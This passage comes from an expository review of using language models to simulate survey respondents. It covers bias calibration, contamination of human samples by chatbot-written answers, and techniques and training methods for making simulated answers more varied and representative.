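A correction can also make the results worse for some groups while improving the overall average. If a model is 15 points too high for men and 3 points too high for women, subtracting the average error of 9 leaves it 6 points too high for men and 6 points too low for women, so the error for women doubles. Krsteski and colleagues saw this in the food survey, where a single correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they reported but raised it from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. Estimating a separate correction for each group avoids this but requires enough human answers from every group.

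The same reasoning applies to new questions and populations. If a model is 9 points too high in one country and 3 points too low in another, applying the first country's correction to the second produces an estimate that is 12 points too low. Some researchers hope to use simulations for people who are hard to reach, or for past periods when nobody asked the question, but calibration cannot help where there are no human answers to calibrate with.

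The correction adjusts a particular estimate, such as an average or a regression coefficient, but leaves the individual simulated answers as biased as they were. A researcher who later uses the same answers to study a different relationship has to calculate a new correction.

### Respondents who answer with AI

All of these methods treat the human answers as the truth, but some of those answers may come from a language model. Ivetta and colleagues cite 2025 research by Zhang indicating that around 34 percent of people use AI tools to help answer survey questions. The share of survey data that is machine-made could be quite different, because people may use the tools only to tidy their wording, and may use them mostly for written answers, where a chatbot saves much more effort than on a five-point scale.

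The metaphor and creativity studies described earlier also report suspicions that some of their human answers were machine-made. They did not measure how often this happened, though, and their tasks were open-ended, which makes a chatbot especially useful. Hullman and colleagues also mention a synthetic survey respondent that Westwood developed in 2025, which suggests that a survey could receive answers with no person involved.

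AI-written answers weaken the correction because they contain the bias it is supposed to remove. In the earlier example, 52 percent of the 500 people agree and the model predicts 61 percent. If 34 percent of them submit a chatbot's answers, and those answers have the same bias as the model's predictions, about 55 percent will appear to agree. The researcher will estimate the model's error at 6 points instead of 9, and the full correction will give 56 percent instead of 53, so about a third of the model's bias remains. If participants in many studies use similar chatbots, the studies will once again share a bias.

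The contaminated sample also makes the model look better than it is. Suppose predictions correlate with people's own answers at 0.3. If 34 percent of the sample submits exactly what the model predicted for them, the correlation rises to about 0.54. With ten predictions per person, the apparent effective sample size for 500 people rises from 545 to about 680. The researcher therefore gets a narrower interval around a less accurate estimate.

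Participants' chatbots will rarely match the researcher's predictions exactly, but even a chatbot from another company may make many of the same errors as the researcher's model. The safest human sample comes from settings where people cannot consult a chatbot, such as face-to-face interviews. Interviews are expensive, but the correction needs only a few hundred answers, and the model's predictions can cover the rest.

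## Ways of drawing more varied answers from models

A human sample can correct an estimate, but it does not make the simulated answers more varied, so researchers have also tried to do that directly. More variety does not always mean more accuracy. If 90 percent of a population supports a policy, a simulation with evenly split answers is less accurate than one in which every answer is in favor. Even a simulation with the correct 90-10 split can assign the minority view to the wrong people.

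### Raising the temperature

The easiest method is to raise the temperature, but this does little when a model strongly favors one answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78 percent of its answers. When they told it to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it chose A every time.

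The reason lies in the model's scores. For two options, the odds of the higher-scoring one are:

odds = e^(difference in scores / temperature)

In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the difference was more than 14. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest setting available to them, a difference of 14 gives odds of about 1,100 to 1. A 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but text often becomes incoherent at much lower temperatures. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas only from 22 to 23, and at 2 the output was often garbled. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that open models at 1.5 broke the required answer format so often that over 70 percent of responses were unusable.

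Temperature has more effect in some settings. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that variety rose steadily as temperature increased to 2. Models thinking in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 produced about as much variety as those thinking in English at 2.

Making answers more varied can also distort their average on a rating scale, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 2, 3, 10, 25 and 60 percent to the ratings 1 through 5, for an average of 4.4. Doubling the temperature spreads the answers out but lowers the average to 3.8, because answers near the top of the scale have more room to move down than up.

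Raising a model's temperature does little to make its answers match human data. Jang and colleagues measured error as total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match people's. The error averaged 0.46 across their full set of 100 questions, and on 20 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced it by only 0.015. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) likewise found that when a model answered as various people, its answers still varied too little at high temperatures, and more of them became invalid.

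### Using several models or several kinds of conversation

Asking several models helps only if they differ, and in the creativity tests described earlier, unrelated models were hardly more varied than models from one family. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) proposes a router, a program that chooses which model to ask, because no one model is always the most varied. Even when a router picks the most varied model available, the answers are limited to views that the available models offer.

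Changing how a conversation works may add more variety. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, had seven models answer 100 open-ended questions and extracted the separate opinions from their answers. In one arrangement, a model answered and then responded to two neutral follow-up questions; in another, five simulated people discussed the question for three rounds. After allowing for chance, about half of the groups of similar opinions found in one arrangement were missing from the other.

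Discussion also made the simulated people more alike. Assigning the model different personas increased the number of opinion categories by 82 percent with follow-up questions, but by only 15 percent in group discussions, where each persona could see what the others had said. Yao measured how many opinions appeared, not how common they are among real people, so the results are more useful for brainstorming than for polling.

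### Asking for several answers at once

Negatively correlated sampling draws several answers from a model so that getting one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper from Meta, did this by simply asking for "four responses that represent diverse values." It compared the results with four separate replies to the same everyday prompts, averaging over the models it tested.

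| Sets of four that included at least one | Separate replies | Replies written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional reply | 15% | 60% |
| Reply expressing survival values | 30% | 53% |

Replies drawn separately lack variety even when the model can write the missing kind, because each draw starts from the same probabilities. If every draw has a 4 percent chance of producing a traditional reply, a set of four will include one about 15 percent of the time. Reaching 60 percent would take about 23 draws. When the model writes all four together, it takes the earlier replies into account in predicting the next one. After a secular reply to someone who is grieving, the instruction to vary the values makes a religious reply more likely.

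The team wanted this variety for preference training, because people cannot express a preference for a kind of reply they never see. They took prompts from PRISM, a collection of people's choices between model replies, and made three training sets. The first contained replies that a single Llama model had written separately, the second contained the original replies from 21 models, and the third contained replies that the Llama model had written together. A GPT-4o judge picked the reply in each set that best fitted a chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers then trained models on these choices and had the judge compare the new models with the originals.

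Models trained on separately written replies fitted the chosen value better only about half the time, close to chance, even when the replies came from 21 models. Models trained on replies that one model wrote together did so about 70 to 90 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that varied options make preferences easier to learn, but the same judge chose the training examples and scored the results. The experiment did not test whether people with traditional values preferred the trained models.

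The team then used this method to generate reply options and collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. Because the data record which of these more varied replies people chose, they allow a test with human preferences.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed asking a model for answers together with their probabilities. They attribute the lack of variety partly to preference training, in which the people who rate answers tend to favor familiar text. Asking for probabilities may not be necessary, though. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, GPT-4o covered 94 percent of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 1,000 answers, and 92 percent when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 97 and 98 percent.

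In a more relevant test for opinion surveys, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of Americans would choose each answer to the 100 Pew questions. The error was 0.22, less than half the 0.46 they got by having it answer as 100 different people. Matching the simulated people to Pew's actual respondents did not reduce their error. Even on the 25 questions where the model's percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people.

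These results agree with the earlier finding that models describe populations better than they impersonate individuals. A researcher can use ordinary software to draw as many random answers as needed from the percentages, but this does not produce realistic combinations of opinions. Pew's results are also widely published, and the percentages may be less accurate for populations that are rare in the training data.

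### Giving each simulated person more detail

Some simulations need a separate answer from each simulated person. In an experiment, Yao assigned the model a different occupation for each answer, using a single sentence. This added about 2.5 times as much variety as the best of four other methods, which included raising the temperature and instructing the model to consider diverse perspectives. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently increase variety, and reduced it on some models. Yao suggests that the extra details may push a model toward stereotypes.

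Jang and colleagues kept the descriptions the same but varied the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. This reduced the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36. Some of the new variation matched real differences between groups, since the correlation between simulated and actual party gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68. But the method works by making the same simulated person answer differently when the prompt changes, so simulated people's opinions may be less stable than those of real people.

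Interviews provide information that demographics leave out. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant, using either demographic information alone or the interview transcript and the participant's other survey answers. The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and removed questions that overlapped closely with the interview.

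| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey answers predicted correctly | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Standard deviation, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

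Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time. Always choosing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time, so demographics alone added only about one percentage point. The richer information made the answers more varied and also more accurate for the people simulated, which is much better evidence than a wider spread alone. Across eight kinds of distortion, the richer information closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between the demographic simulation and the participants.

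The improvement did not extend to games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices were off by 0.29 on average with the richer information and 0.27 without it. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, whatever information the model was given about the person.

The method is also limited by the need to interview a real person about their life for each simulated one. It makes most sense when researchers plan to ask many further questions. A shorter interview may be enough, because using only a random fifth of each transcript still gave 67.1 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey, compared with 69.4 percent for the full transcript.

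Bang and colleagues, whose method is described earlier, need no interviews because they invent the lasting differences between people. They draw people's traits at random but link two of them, so that less engaged people depart from their party more often than highly engaged people do.

The researchers then made each person's answers less random, equivalent to lowering the temperature to 0.15. With an open Qwen model, simulated people switched sides on 7.4 percent of questions when asked again, close to the 8.1 percent for real people. Descriptions with random hobbies and routines instead of political traits reproduced the correlations between questions less well, so longer prompts alone did not explain the benefit.

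The simulated people were still too easy to influence with this method. News-style messages moved real people's opinions on the topics they addressed by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They moved the Qwen model's simulated opinions by 0.64 with ordinary descriptions and by 0.39 to 0.48 with the new ones. The method is also not designed to match individuals. A simulated Republican who disagrees with the party on taxes may help make the simulated population realistic, but the real Republican with the same demographics may disagree about something else or not at all.

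### Training models for variety

These methods work around tendencies that models acquire in training, while retraining is meant to change those tendencies. Jang and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 2, an open model, by asking them to choose among options with stated probabilities. The average error rose at every stage, from 0.24 before the model was trained to follow instructions to 0.44 at the end of training.

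Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed what training rewards. Their method, DARLING, has a model write several answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides which ones mean the same thing. The reward for each answer is:

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug," and the other two are unique. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, a share of 2/3, while each unique joke differs from all three, a share of 1. The reward is the joke's quality score multiplied by this share. If a bug joke has a quality score of 0.9 and a unique joke has 0.7, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.7, so training favors the unique one. A nonsensical answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward, however unusual it is.

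| | Distinct answers | Win rate on a quality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| After training for quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| After DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

In this case, training for variety did not reduce quality. A larger Llama model also improved on both measures. But another language model judged quality, and the test of variety counted distinct answers without checking whether each was as common as it is among people. DARLING could even make a survey simulation less accurate. If two opinions get the same quality score, the rarer one receives a larger reward, which pushes the model toward an even split when the population may be divided 95 to 5.

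Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models directly on the spread of people's answers. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions from American surveys and the percentage of each of 22 groups that chose each option. If pᵢ is the share of a group that chose an option and qᵢ is the model's probability for it, the training penalty is:

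penalty = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The penalty is zero only when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the group's answers, so exaggerating the majority view raises it. If a group splits 60–40 and the model predicts 95–5, for example, the penalty is 0.56.

On questions that were not in the training data, the training reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's by 32 to 46 percent compared with the best alternative. For the largest model, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Random samples of real respondents had a distance of 0.031, so a clear gap remained. The models also improved on another organization's survey and for groups they had not trained on, such as particular age ranges.

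This is a stronger test than counting different answers, but it covers only American surveys and broad groups, such as Democrats or people in the South. Predicting an individual's answers still requires information about that person. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers. It predicted 75.2 percent of General Social Survey answers correctly when given each person's interview and survey answers, but only 62.2 percent when given demographics alone.

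### Training several models on the same data

*Monoculture Robust Learning*, by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, is a mathematical study of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. It examines when one dataset can produce several models that rarely all fail the same person, which depends on why the models fail.

Training more models on the same data will not help if the data lack the necessary information. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random dataset of n people will include none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of 1 percent, this probability is 37 percent with 100 people and 0.7 percent with 500. Models trained on a dataset without the group may all reject its qualified members.

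In other cases, the failure comes from random choices made during training, which are set by a seed. Training again with a new seed can then help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for algorithms whose prediction for a person depends mostly on the seed and rarely changes with the dataset. If q is the chance that one model fails a person, and ρ is the chance that two datasets lead to different predictions with the same seed, the chance that k models all fail is at most:

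(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets if q is below one half. For example, if q is 5 percent and ρ is 0.01 percent, the limit for three models is about 0.13 percent for at least 99 percent of datasets. An algorithm that is consistent across datasets can therefore produce useful variety across seeds.

Such consistency requires a lot of data, so dividing a larger dataset among the models is usually more efficient. Each model then learns from less data, but their errors are independent. The theorems have not yet been extended to models that generate text, and the study includes no test on real decisions about people.
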